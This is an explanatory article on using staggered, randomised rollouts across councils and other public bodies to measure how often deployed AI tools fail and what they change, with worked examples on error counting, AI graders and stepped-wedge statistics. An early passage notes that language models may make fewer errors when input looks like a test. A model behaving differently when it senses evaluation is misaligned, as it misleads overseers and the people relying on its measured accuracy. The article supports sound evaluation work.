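# Using staggered rollouts across public bodies to evaluate deployed AI systems

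## What is being tested, and why public bodies might serve as the test

Public bodies of the same kind, such as hospitals, councils, schools or police forces, often do much the same work under the same laws for different populations. Many now buy AI systems, and when several buy the same one, they seldom start on the same day. One council might switch it on in spring and its neighbour in autumn. During the months between, evaluators can compare bodies that use the system with similar bodies that do not have it yet. Such a staggered rollout is close to an experiment, and it is a real one if someone assigns the starting dates at random.

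Staggered rollouts might show how often an AI system goes wrong in ordinary use, what it changes, and whether each finding holds at a public body that took no part. The unit of study is the site, which is one public body, or one branch of it, that adopts the system as a whole.

### Why laboratory tests leave the question open

Developers mostly test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for trials that randomise people's access to AI, argues that benchmarks, leaderboards and audits give no assurance about performance in different domains or for different groups of users. One reason is that a benchmark fixes the input, whereas a social worker's input may be a rambling conversation from a home visit. Another is that errors can be caught or missed after the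 system produces its output. Someone with twenty minutes to check a draft will catch errors that a colleague with two minutes misses. A test of the model alone therefore cannot measure the error rate in the finished document, which depends on the tool, the staff and the procedure together.

This problem is generally called external validity, which concerns whether evidence from one setting supports a claim about another. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) list populations, time periods and workflows among the things that can differ. One of their examples is a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They accept its close match with specialists' gradings as good evidence for that one task. They treat its ability to guide referrals at a particular clinic as a separate question, since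 image quality and patients vary. They also point out that randomly splitting one dataset into training and test portions can leave the same artefact in both, so a model can pass without the competence the test was supposed to measure.

Language models can behave differently when the input looks like a test. If a model makes fewer errors when tested, its laboratory scores will overstate its accuracy in real use. Evaluating the model on real casework avoids this problem, at least if evaluators leave the inputs unchanged and check the results afterwards. Laboratory tests are still worth running because only they can be done before the system is used on anyone's case.

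### What many sites offer that one pilot does not

A pilot usually follows laboratory testing, with one public body, such as a council, trying the system for a few months. This can show how often the finished work at that body contains errors, but it can measure little else reliably. If complaints fall after the start date, the tool may be the cause, or the council may have hired staff, changed its forms or come out of a bad winter. Reviewers also can't learn how much the next council would differ, however many documents they read, because the pilot covers only one council.

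A group of bodies doing parallel work helps with both problems. Their duties are similar, so evaluators can measure the same outcome at every site. Their populations and case mix (the make-up of the cases each site handles) differ, so a weakness confined to unusual cases may show up. A shared supplier means that the sites run at least nominally the same product. Staggered dates provide concurrent controls, which are sites still without the system while others have it. Both groups face the same outside conditions, such as a bad winter. Public bodies also routinely keep administrative records. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central handbook on evaluation, recommends common measures for programmes made up of many local projects, preferably with some drawn from administrative systems because these are comparable.

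Each of these advantages can fail. Two councils may record the same event differently. Bodies that share a supplier may still run different configurations, meaning the model version, prompts, thresholds, local tuning and connected data in use at each site. The most serious problem is that the bodies that start first have usually volunteered. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) gives a hypothetical example. Some 300 of England's roughly 6,000 GP practices sign up to pilot a system that warns of worsening lung disease, and every practice gets it a year later. Practices with the sickest patients may have been the keenest to sign up, so simply comparing the pilot practices with the rest would mislead.

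The evaluators in the story try to correct for this by matching patients and practices on recorded characteristics and comparing changes over time. They estimate a 15% reduction in flare-ups. However, matching only deals with recorded differences, and HM Treasury's *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026) warns that no analysis can establish that there are no unrecorded ones. A randomised trial would have avoided this problem and, according to the UK Government, would have been technically feasible if planned from the start.

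### Twenty-four councils

In an invented example, 24 councils adopt the same AI tool, which drafts social-care notes that a social worker then corrects and signs off. No council has the tool in the first of the study's five quarters, and six start using it in each later quarter. Reviewers check 200 notes from each council every quarter, whether or not it has the tool yet. A failure is a material factual error in the final note, and the failure rate with the tool averages 2%.

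| Quarter | Councils with the tool | Councils without it | Notes checked, with the tool | Notes checked, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 18 | 6 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 24 | 0 | 4,800 | 0 |
| Total | | | 12,000 | 12,000 |

If the councils' start dates are drawn by lot, this is a stepped-wedge design, a trial in which all sites begin without the system and switch to it at randomly assigned dates. The equal totals at the bottom of the table are slightly misleading, because the average note written with the tool dates from quarter 4 and the average note written without it from quarter 2. Comparing the two columns directly would mix the tool's effect with the effects of anything else that changed in that half year. The analysis therefore has to separate calendar time (the date, which all sites share)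 from exposure time (how long a given site has had the system). Only quarters 2 to 4 include both councils with the tool and councils without it.

### Three questions

**How often does the system fail?** The failure rate is the share of cases handled with the AI system in which a defined error occurs. Competent reviewers can measure it by checking a sample of these cases, without a control group. In the example, reviewers should find about 240 failures among the 12,000 notes written with the tool.

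Whether a system appears to increase errors can depend on whether they are counted per rejection or per application. In another of the UK Government's hypothetical cases, a system flags suspicious grant applications. Officers with the system reject 10% of 20,000 applications, officers without it reject 5% of another 20,000, and applicants overturn the same share of rejections on appeal in both groups. The UK Government takes this as a sign that the extra rejections did not come at the expense of legitimate applicants. But officers with the system reject twice as many applications, so they also have twice as many rejections overturned, which doubles the error rate per application. If applicants overturned 4% of rejections, 40 people would be wrongly refused without the system and 80 with it.

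**What does the system change?** An AI system's effect is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it, at the same site and time. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so measuring the effect requires a control group. For example, suppose 2% of the notes that social workers write with an AI tool contain a material error. If 3% of the notes they write unaided contain one, the tool has removed a third of the errors. If only 1% do, the tool has doubled them. The 2% failure rate alone doesn't show which has happened.

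In a third invented case from the UK Government, civil servants use a language model to help write briefing notes for ministers, and evaluators measure the two quantities separately. They look for hallucinations, false statements that the model has made up, only in the group with the model, because the other group has no model output to inspect. In both groups, they score accuracy and quality, at 80% with the model and 81% without it, and record the time per note, 3 hours 15 minutes with the model and 4 hours 55 minutes without it. Good performance by the system on its own would not have shown whether the briefings got better or quicker to write. Mukundan and colleagues similarly argue that a model may predict outcomes accurately even though decisions based on its scores fail to improve those outcomes.

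"Without the system" also needs a definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unsanctioned use of AI in the control group among the threats to such trials, and staff at a council still waiting for its official tool may well paste their notes into a public chatbot. If they do, the study compares the tool with unofficial AI rather than with unaided work. Either comparison can be worth making, but each has a different estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. The UK Government asks evaluators to document what business as usual involves before the rollout begins, which is probably the most useful advice in the document.

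**How far does either answer vary between sites?** An average failure rate of 2% could mean that all 24 councils have a rate of 2%, or that 23 have a rate of 1% and one has a rate of 25%. A minister might accept the first situation but would have to act on the second.

Raw figures exaggerate the differences between councils. If every council's true failure rate were exactly 2%, a batch of 200 notes would contain four failures on average, but chance alone would put about 96% of batches anywhere from one to eight. A league table for a single quarter could easily show one council at 0.5% and another at 4% even if their true rates were the same. Between-site variation means the true differences that remain after removing this sampling noise.

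Failure rates and effects can also vary separately. A council with difficult cases may have many errors with the tool and just as many without it. Its failure rate is then unusual, but the tool's effect there is not. Both kinds of variation matter when predicting results at a target site, which is a site outside the study. Transport means using results from tested sites to estimate the result at a target site, under stated assumptions. The average across tested sites is a good enough estimate if sites barely differ, but if they differ a lot, somebody has to find out why before the average is of much use.

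### What UK guidance recommends

The May 2026 revision of the *Magenta Book* left the 2025 guidance on evaluating AI systems in place and refers readers to it. The revision's new material on AI is about using AI to carry out evaluations, according to HM Treasury's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026).

The UK Government observes that digital delivery gives evaluators unusual control over who can use a system and when. It says they might randomise access itself, the date of access, or encouragement to use a system that is open to everyone. If a gradual rollout is already planned, it suggests that randomising the dates may fit best. HM Treasury also counts a phased start among the circumstances that favour an experiment, and includes stepped-wedge trials in its list of methods. It adds that outcomes for the early group must appear before the later group starts. Errors in notes would easily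 appear in time, but an outcome that takes a year, such as a move into residential care, would not, because in the example the last councils get the tool nine months after the first.

The UK Government leaves open whether to randomise individuals or whole sites, and notes that individual randomisation needs smaller samples. That advantage may not hold for a note-drafting tool, because colleagues in one office share templates, supervisors and tips. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises evaluators to match the unit of randomisation to the way participants affect one another. Even without such sharing, randomising social workers within a single council would not measure variation between councils.

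The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* (2025), written for police forces that develop AI tools, also puts randomised trials first. Its fallback is difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes change over time in two non-randomised groups. The paper does not mention randomising the start date, although a tool that spreads from force to force offers that opportunity. The College expects independent evaluation of almost any tool intended for national rollout, and it asks forces to send in their results so that others can find them.

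The advice differs on systems that change during the study. HM Treasury says experiments suit interventions that stay the same throughout delivery and are less feasible when the intervention adapts. The UK Government expects AI systems to change, through deliberate improvement, learning in use or the arrival of a better model. It recommends flexible plans, repeated evaluations and a record of which model the body used and how. The example lasts fifteen months, which is a long time for a supplier to leave a language model unchanged. Evaluators can try to keep the version fixed, or they can log every change and accept that results from later quarters may be for a different product. Keeping the version fixed makes the results easier to interpret, but the tool may be obsolete by the time they are available.

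The UK Government is more optimistic than HM Treasury about detecting impacts that differ between groups of people. It names several causes, including unrepresentative training data and interfaces that some disabled people find hard to use, and holds that trials can detect such differences if the samples are large enough. Evaluators may need to over-sample small groups, then correct for this when they calculate the overall result. HM Treasury considers experiments typically weak at this, and the example suggests why. Suppose that one note in twenty records a conversation held through an interpreter. All the councils together would supply about 600 such notes written with the tool, with about 12 failures at the average rate. That might be enough to notice a doubling of the rate. A single council in a single quarter would supply ten such notes, most likely with no failures. The College of Policing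 asks forces to map in advance which groups a tool might affect differently, and suggests surveys and interviews to explain why performance varies between locations.

Whether a result holds elsewhere gets less attention. The UK Government wants evaluators to be open about the limits of their findings, and asks for further evaluation wherever a body applies a system in a new context or changes it significantly. Read strictly, that would require a new study at every council. HM Treasury, in a footnote, offers two ways to support a wider claim: test in many contexts, or understand how the intervention worked and infer from that where else it should work. A rollout across 24 councils tests in more contexts than most pilots could. But HM Treasury also notes, in the annex on methods, that trials work best when the intervention is carried out uniformly, which can make their results less generalisable.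 Requiring all 24 councils to use the tool in one prescribed way would give a cleaner estimate of its effect, but the result would be a poorer guide for another council that used it differently.

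## How failures are counted, and when counts from different sites can be compared

The 24 councils' true failure rate is 2%, but nobody can observe it directly. A council has only a count of the errors that somebody noticed, which depends on who looked, which notes they read, and what they could check them against. Councils that check differently will get different counts even if the tool performs identically at all of them.

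### Staff reports and complaints

The cheapest way to count errors is to wait for staff to report them. To measure how much this misses in hospitals, the US health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, took harm events from an earlier investigation and checked whether the hospitals' own incident-reporting and surveillance systems had captured them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that about half were missing. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 events at 154 hospitals, 49% were missing and another 16% were unclear. Staff had not considered 46% of the missing events to be harm. Even fewer events reach central registers. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals passed on only 5 of the 15 captured events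 that outside bodies required them to report.

These events did not involve AI, and failures of a note-drafting tool are probably harder to count. In the council example, a failure is an error that the social worker misses when checking the draft, so the person best placed to report it is unaware of it.

Staff also differ in how they check AI output. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* describes a study in which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities. A passage quoted in Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* adds that social workers differ significantly in how reliable they think the tools are and how they see their own role as the "human in the loop". In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK GPs, 41% of those using AI scribes (tools that listen to a consultation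 and draft the note) said they corrected nearly all the documentation, while 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less.

A staggered rollout can make this problem worse. If councils get the form for reporting errors at the same time as the tool, reports will rise at every council on its start date, whether or not the notes contain more errors.

Complaints depend on the person described in the note reading it, spotting the error and having the confidence to object, which all vary with the population a council serves. Reports and complaints are a poor basis for an error rate, but they are still worth collecting because they can reveal a kind of error that nobody had thought to define.

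### Automatic logs

Logs cover every case at almost no cost, but they record what users did, which is only loosely linked to errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. The supplier measured the share of the AI's words that each doctor changed, and the doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words, about four times the share that family doctors changed, but they reported no quality concerns in the 26 notes they formally assessed. Presumably they just wanted their notes written differently. Unedited notes are also hard to interpret, because the doctor may have found the note perfect or may not have read it.

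Logs can also miss a large failure. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a scribe rollout at the University of Wisconsin's hospitals. To simplify the new note template, staff left out an automatic list of the visit's diagnoses, and the accuracy of diagnostic coding fell from 79% to 35%. The monitoring system tracked use of the tool, time spent on notes and after-hours work. In the four weeks when the problem surfaced, the confidence intervals for the changes in all three measures included zero. People found the problem by reading the records of 797 visits.

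### Reviewing a random sample

When reviewers check a random sample of notes, the error count doesn't depend on somebody happening to notice a mistake. Blinded reviewers also don't know which council a note came from or whether the AI tool drafted it, so their expectations affect the count less.

The Davis pilot had neither feature. Taylor and colleagues asked each doctor to assess 20 drafts from their own clinics, but most assessed fewer, for a total of 356. The doctors did have an advantage over any outside reviewer because they had been in the room. Someone who sees only the finished note can spot a contradiction but is unlikely to spot an omission, and omissions were the most common error, occurring in 18% of drafts. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies have several reviewers compare notes with transcripts of the recordings.

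Missing assessments can bias the count, because reviewers may skip the awkward cases. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, show that standard methods can then give confidence intervals that exclude the true value far too often. They propose combining a model that predicts the missing ratings with weights that correct for which raters and content are missing. This works if either part is good enough, but it assumes that raters and content with the same recorded characteristics produce the same ratings everywhere. Councils would do better to prevent the problem by assigning the sampled notes to reviewers and following up until every note is assessed.

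The definition of a failure can affect the reported rate as much as the method does. Of the 356 Davis drafts, 32% had some quality concern, 11.5% contained a hallucination and 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Any of these could appear in a report as "the error rate". *Beyond human ears*, a paper on the risks of AI scribes, notes that some published hallucination rates cover only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions. All three Davis figures describe drafts, so the rates in final notes could be much lower.

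### Correcting for what reviewers miss

Even careful reviewers overlook some errors and flag some notes that are sound. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a review catches. Specificity is the share of sound notes that it passes, so one minus specificity is the false-alarm rate. If p is the true failure rate, the recorded rate q is:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose two of the councils have a true failure rate of 2%. Council A's reviewers can listen to recordings of the conversations and catch 90% of errors. Council B has deleted its recordings, and its reviewers catch 50%. Reviewers at both councils wrongly flag 0.5% of correct notes.

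| | Council A | Council B |
|---|---|---|
| True failures per 10,000 notes | 200 | 200 |
| True failures caught | 180 | 100 |
| Sound notes wrongly flagged | 49 | 49 |
| Recorded failure rate | 2.29% | 1.49% |

Council A appears to have 50% more failures than Council B, but the gap comes entirely from how the notes were reviewed. Checking more notes would not remove the gap, and would make it look more certain by reducing the sampling noise in both figures.

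If evaluators know the sensitivity and specificity, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction gives 0.0179 / 0.895 = 2% for Council A and 0.0099 / 0.495 = 2% for Council B. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to grading by AI models, with a confidence interval for the corrected rate.

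Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of notes whose true status they have established by a better method. When failures are rare, small errors in the specificity estimate can cause large errors in the corrected failure rate. Suppose Council A's evaluators check 200 sound notes and find one false alarm. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate then runs from almost zero to about 2.8%, which is higher than the recorded failure rate of 2.29%. The corrected failure rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 2.5%.

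A grader can seem accurate and still be too error-prone to count rare failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automatic classifier to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. If a grader with the same accuracy checked notes with a true failure rate of 2%, it would record a rate of 4.9%, and nearly two-thirds of the notes it flagged would be sound.

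### Grading by another AI model

Wisconsin's professional coders spent 598 hours on manual review, which is why automating it is appealing. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI graders in healthcare, cites one that assessed a summary of patient records in 22 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for a doctor. Its scores agreed strongly with those of clinicians.

A grader's scores can agree closely with those of professionals even when it misses failures it should find. Afshar and colleagues built an AI coder whose compliance scores correlated at 0.97 with the professionals' scores, but its recall was only 66%, so it missed about a third of the diagnosis codes it should have found.

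*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined missed failures in a commercial chatbot that takes food and drink orders. In 100 scripted test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the automatic pass-or-fail check flagged no conversations. The AI grader behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. However, its scoring form had only three categories, so it filed nearly all of these under "brand voice", and the pass-or-fail check did not use its scores anyway. An evaluator given only the pass rate would have seen no sign of the defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot fix such a count, because a check that never registers a quality failure will record zero whatever the true rate.

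AI graders have had mixed results on hospital documents. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with downloadable weights on German texts. In letters to cancer patients, the graders caught between 13% and 90% of harmful errors, depending on the model and its instructions. The grader that caught 90% also raised many false alarms. Closed models, which the audit left out, may do better. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that a grader's overall performance estimates came close to doctors' on one task, evaluating answers to patients' questions about surgery. AI graders can work, but each one needs testing on the task it will do.

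### Why a grader's calibration may not carry over

Testing a grader at one council may not be enough, because its sensitivity depends on the mix of errors, which varies from place to place. For example, a grader might catch 95% of wrong dates but only 30% of statements attributed to the wrong person. At a council where 80% of errors are wrong dates and 20% are misattributions, its sensitivity would be 82%. At a council that mostly records family meetings, 30% of errors might be wrong dates and 70% misattributions, and its sensitivity would be about 50%. Correcting the second council's count with the first council's sensitivity would give an estimated failure rate of 1.2% when the true rate was 2%. These figures are invented, but in the UK survey 38% of GPs using scribes reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room.

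Failure counts may also be hard to compare across languages. In *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, Meng (2026) asked a digital receptionist in a financial institution's lobby equivalent questions in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. Scores differed between languages in 14 of 27 groups of questions. Without human review, nobody can tell whether the receptionist answered worse in one language or the grader marked that language differently. The automatic risk check also labelled some low-scoring answers "excellent".

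*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a "transport test" to check whether a grader's calibration still holds. Evaluators collect trusted labels for some outputs of one system and fit a function that predicts those labels from a cheap grader's scores. For each new system, time period or group of users, they then collect a few new trusted labels and test whether the average gap between label and prediction is zero. If it isn't, they recalibrate or refuse to report an absolute score. The test checks only the grader's calibration, so a council could pass it and still have an unusual failure rate.

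Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts from a public chatbot site, with a calibration fitted to one version of Meta's Llama model. The calibration held for a rerun of the same model, a larger model and a version with different instructions. It failed for a version told to be unhelpful, where the calibrated scores overstated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate coding experiment, a model grading its own work also failed the test, by 0.065.

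This is encouraging, but the main experiment compared systems, not public bodies, and took its trusted labels from a stronger AI model, GPT-5. It therefore doesn't show that a calibration made at one public body holds at another. An average error of zero can also hide errors that cancel, such as leniency on long notes and harshness on short ones. The suggested audit of 50 to 200 labels suits quality scores better than rare failures, because 200 council notes would contain only about four failures, too few to reveal a bias of half a percentage point.

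Correcting AI grades without checking that the grader is equally accurate on both models can be worse than not correcting them at all. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. The better model was ahead by 4.8 percentage points, but raw AI grades put it about 12 points behind. Applying one shared calibration to both models put it 33 points behind with one grader and 22 with another, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. Both graders were much worse at marking the better model's answers, and the shared calibration magnified the effect of that mismatch. Calibrating each model separately with the same formula removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to be useful.

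Fiedler had more success with PPI++. This method starts from the average human label for each system, then adjusts it using the difference between the average AI grade on all outputs and the average on the labelled ones. If the AI grader is poor, its grades get little weight and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In the biology comparison, the estimated gap was in the right direction but too large, at roughly 14 points. To use this method for the councils, people would need to review a random sample of outputs at every council, and the AI grades would serve only to make the estimates more precise.

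### Making counts comparable

The councils first need a shared written definition of a failure, with examples, that settles whether omissions count and what makes an error material. One central team should then apply it to a random sample of final notes with the councils' names removed. Each reviewer's workload should be spread across all the councils, so that a harsh reviewer affects every council's count about equally.

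Central review does not solve Council B's problem, because the central reviewers would still lack recordings. A second reviewer should therefore independently check a subsample from every council, and a third person should settle disagreements. Suppose the first reviewer finds 18 real errors and the second finds 15, with 12 found by both. The first reviewer caught 12 of the second's 15, so the first reviewer's estimated sensitivity is 80%. This is probably too high, because both reviewers will tend to miss the same difficult errors. A subsample of 100 notes contains only about two failures, so evaluators will have to pool councils that keep similar records to get a usable estimate.

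Notes written without the tool need the same treatment. If a review has the same sensitivity and specificity for both kinds of note, the false-alarm term drops out of the comparison, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows for a similar problem in drug discovery:

recorded difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Council A's review would shrink a true difference of one percentage point to about 0.9 points, which is tolerable. But using different reviews for notes written with and without the tool can reverse the result. Suppose, as before, that the tool cuts the share of notes with errors from 3% to 2%. If a review like Council B's records 1.99% for the unaided notes and a review like Council A's records 2.29% for the notes written with the tool, the tool appears to have added errors.

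*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports scores for 18 pairs of clinician-written and AI-generated notes from the same appointments, all rated on the same scale. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 against 4.67 out of 5), while the AI's scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94). Eighteen pairs are too few for firm conclusions, but an evaluation that counted only false statements would have missed the difference in thoroughness, which was the larger of the two.

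Using the same AI grader for AI-written and human-written notes may not make the comparison fair. In Pakull and colleagues' audit, experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 85% of comparisons, while one of the better AI graders preferred it in 66%. When the order of the two texts changed, all six graders switched towards the AI-written one more often than towards the human-written one. Human reviewers may not stay blind to who wrote a note, since the experts agreed almost perfectly on which summaries seemed human-written.

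Evaluators also have to start reviewing unaided notes before the tool arrives. They could pull old notes from the files later, but a council without an AI tool probably had no reason to record the conversations, so there may be no recordings to check the notes against.

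## What a staggered rollout can identify

A fair count shows how many errors the finished notes contain, but not how many they would have contained without the tool. The rollout itself has to provide that comparison. In this example, we assume that a lottery assigned the councils to four groups of six, labelled A to D in the order in which they start. The table shows how many quarters each group has used the tool, including the current one.

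| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Reading down a column compares different councils in the same quarter. The lottery makes this comparison fair on average, although six councils can easily have more errors than another six by chance. Reading along a row follows the same councils over time, which removes those chance differences between councils but mixes the tool's effect with everything else that changed. The usual analysis combines both comparisons.

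### The standard model

Michael Hussey and James Hughes published the model that most analysts start from in 2007:

Y<sub>ijk</sub> = μ + β<sub>j</sub> + δX<sub>ij</sub> + α<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>ijk</sub>

Here Y is 1 if note k from council i in quarter j contains an error and 0 if not. The period effect β<sub>j</sub> covers whatever raises or lowers errors everywhere in quarter j, and the site effect α<sub>i</sub> covers whatever makes council i better or worse than average throughout. X<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if council i has the tool in quarter j and 0 otherwise, so δ is the change in the error rate that the tool causes. The last term is noise. Analysts often prefer a logistic version when errors are rare, but the linear one is easier to follow.

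One comparison that contributes to δ uses quarters 1 and 2. Only group A gets the tool between those quarters, so subtracting the change in the other three groups' error rate from the change in A's gives an estimate of the effect. *A Generalized Difference-in-Differences Estimator for Randomized Stepped-Wedge and Observational Staggered Adoption Settings* (2024) shows that several standard estimators are weighted averages of such two-by-two comparisons. When councils differ a lot, or reviewers check many notes at each, the model's estimate depends mainly on changes within councils.

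Other comparisons are less reliable. Between quarters 4 and 5, only group D adopts the tool, and every other council already has it. The model still uses groups A, B and C as controls for D, which is valid only if the tool's effect on them has stopped changing.

### When the effect changes with use

The model's single δ represents an effect that is complete in the first quarter and constant afterwards. This is implausible for a tool whose results depend on how carefully staff check drafts, because they may get better at spotting its typical mistakes or stop looking for them.

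Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, worked out what the model estimates when the effect depends on exposure time. The estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at each exposure time. The weights add up to one, but some can be negative. In *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* (Halkiewicz and Alexeev, 2026), the weight on the effect in the s-th period of use, for a design with T periods and a separate fixed effect for each site, is:

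w(s) = 6(T − s)[(T² − 1) − (2T − 1)s] / [T(T + 1)(T − 1)(T − 2)]

With five quarters, the weights are 1.0, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. To illustrate their effect, suppose that 3% of unaided notes contain an error throughout the study and that staff steadily improve at using the tool.

| Quarter of use | Notes checked | Error rate with the tool | Effect (percentage points) | Weight | Effect × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
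| First | 4,800 | 2.8% | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.20 |
| Second | 3,600 | 2.0% | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.30 |
| Third | 2,400 | 1.2% | −1.8 | −0.1 | +0.18 |
| Fourth | 1,200 | 0.4% | −2.6 | −0.2 | +0.52 |
| Total | 12,000 | | | 1.0 | +0.20 |

The error rate across all 12,000 notes is still 2%. The tool lowers the error rate in every quarter of use, by an average of 1.4 points over the four, yet the standard model's estimate is a 0.2-point increase. The comparison between quarters 4 and 5 shows why. Group D's error rate falls from 3.0% to 2.8% when it gets the tool, while the rate for group A, which is still learning, falls from 1.2% to 0.4%. With A as the control, the tool appears to raise D's error rate by 0.6 points.

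Treating the site effects as random draws helps a little. If the correlation between notes from the same council is 0.01, the estimate is about +0.1 instead of +0.2. Ignoring the correlation gives weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, none of them negative, and an estimate of −0.6. This estimate at least has the right sign, but it gives no weight to the fourth quarter of use. If staff grew careless instead of improving, the bias would reverse and make the tool look better than it was.

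### Estimating each exposure time separately

Evaluators can fix this by estimating a separate effect for each exposure time instead of a single δ, with δ<sub>1</sub> for the first quarter of use, δ<sub>2</sub> for the second, and so on. They can then report the whole curve or its plain average, which is the time-averaged effect (−1.4 points in the example). The estimate of this average is unbiased whatever the shape of the curve.

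Allowing the effect to vary with length of use makes the estimates less precise. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies*, found that keeping the same statistical power commonly takes 1.5 to 3 times the sample, and often much more. Late effects are the hardest to estimate precisely because few sites reach them. All 24 councils provide data on the first quarter of use, but only group A provides data on the fourth.

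The paper's preprint, Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2025), gives sample sizes for a trial with six start dates and four sites starting on each. Estimating the effect in the first period of use required roughly 100 people per site per period, and estimating it in the sixth required nearly 800. Estimating the average effect required about 200 over all six periods, but only 100 over the first three. The published version revised the overall range, so these figures are rough.

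Two of their other findings bear on how to plan a rollout. Extra periods before anyone starts are surprisingly useful. In one set-up, a single extra baseline period raised power by about eight percentage points, and three raised it by about 18. Extra periods after everyone has started add very little, so a team with money for one more quarter of reviewing should spend it before the tool arrives. If there are good grounds to think that the effect settles after, for example, one quarter, evaluators can estimate the effect in that quarter separately and assume a constant effect from then on. In some designs at least, this gives slightly more power than discarding the data from the settling-in period.

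### Why the last quarter adds so little

In quarter 5 every council has the tool. Suppose the error rate that quarter is half a point lower than expected at all 24 councils. The tool may have improved, or a mild winter may have given everyone more time to write. Because no council is working without the tool, the data cannot separate the two explanations, and the model assigns the whole change to the period effect.

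Halkiewicz and Alexeev prove this in general. Any linear estimator unaffected by period effects must give the sites in each period weights that sum to zero. A period in which all the sites are using the tool therefore provides information only about differences between them, such as the gap between councils in their fourth quarter of use and councils in their first, and not about the level of the effect.

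Councils reach their fourth quarter of use only in quarter 5, when no unaided councils remain for comparison. The effect of that fourth quarter therefore has to be estimated by adding two differences, the one between experienced councils and beginners in quarter 5 and the one between beginners and unaided councils in earlier quarters. This works only if being a beginner has the same effect in quarter 5 as it had before.

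### How much change the standard model tolerates

Nobody expects an effect to be exactly constant, so evaluators need to know how much variation makes the standard model unreliable. Halkiewicz and Alexeev measure this with their "adequacy radius". They divide the typical (root-mean-square) deviation of the exposure-time effects from their average by the effect that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting. The radius is the largest value of this ratio at which the standard model's 95% confidence interval still contains the true average at least 90% of the time.

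For a balanced stepped wedge with fixed site effects, the radius is between 0.119 and 0.124 for any design with four or more periods. With random site effects, it can reach 0.26 if notes from the same site are barely correlated, but it is between 0.12 and 0.16 for realistic correlations. I estimate from the council numbers that 200 notes per council per quarter would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about one percentage point.

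A variation of 0.12 or 0.13 points between quarters of use is then enough to make the interval unreliable, and the learning curve in the example varies by about 0.9 points.

More gradual changes in the effect also bias the standard estimate. In a simulated 24-site design, Halkiewicz and Alexeev had the effect grow linearly from 0.5 to 1.5 times its planned size. The estimate fell short of the true average by 62% of the planned effect, and its 95% interval contained that average only 59% of the time. Adding sites narrows the interval but does not reduce the bias.

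### Keeping some councils waiting

A wait-list helps because the few sites on it, which receive the tool only after the study ends, provide concurrent controls in every period, including the last.

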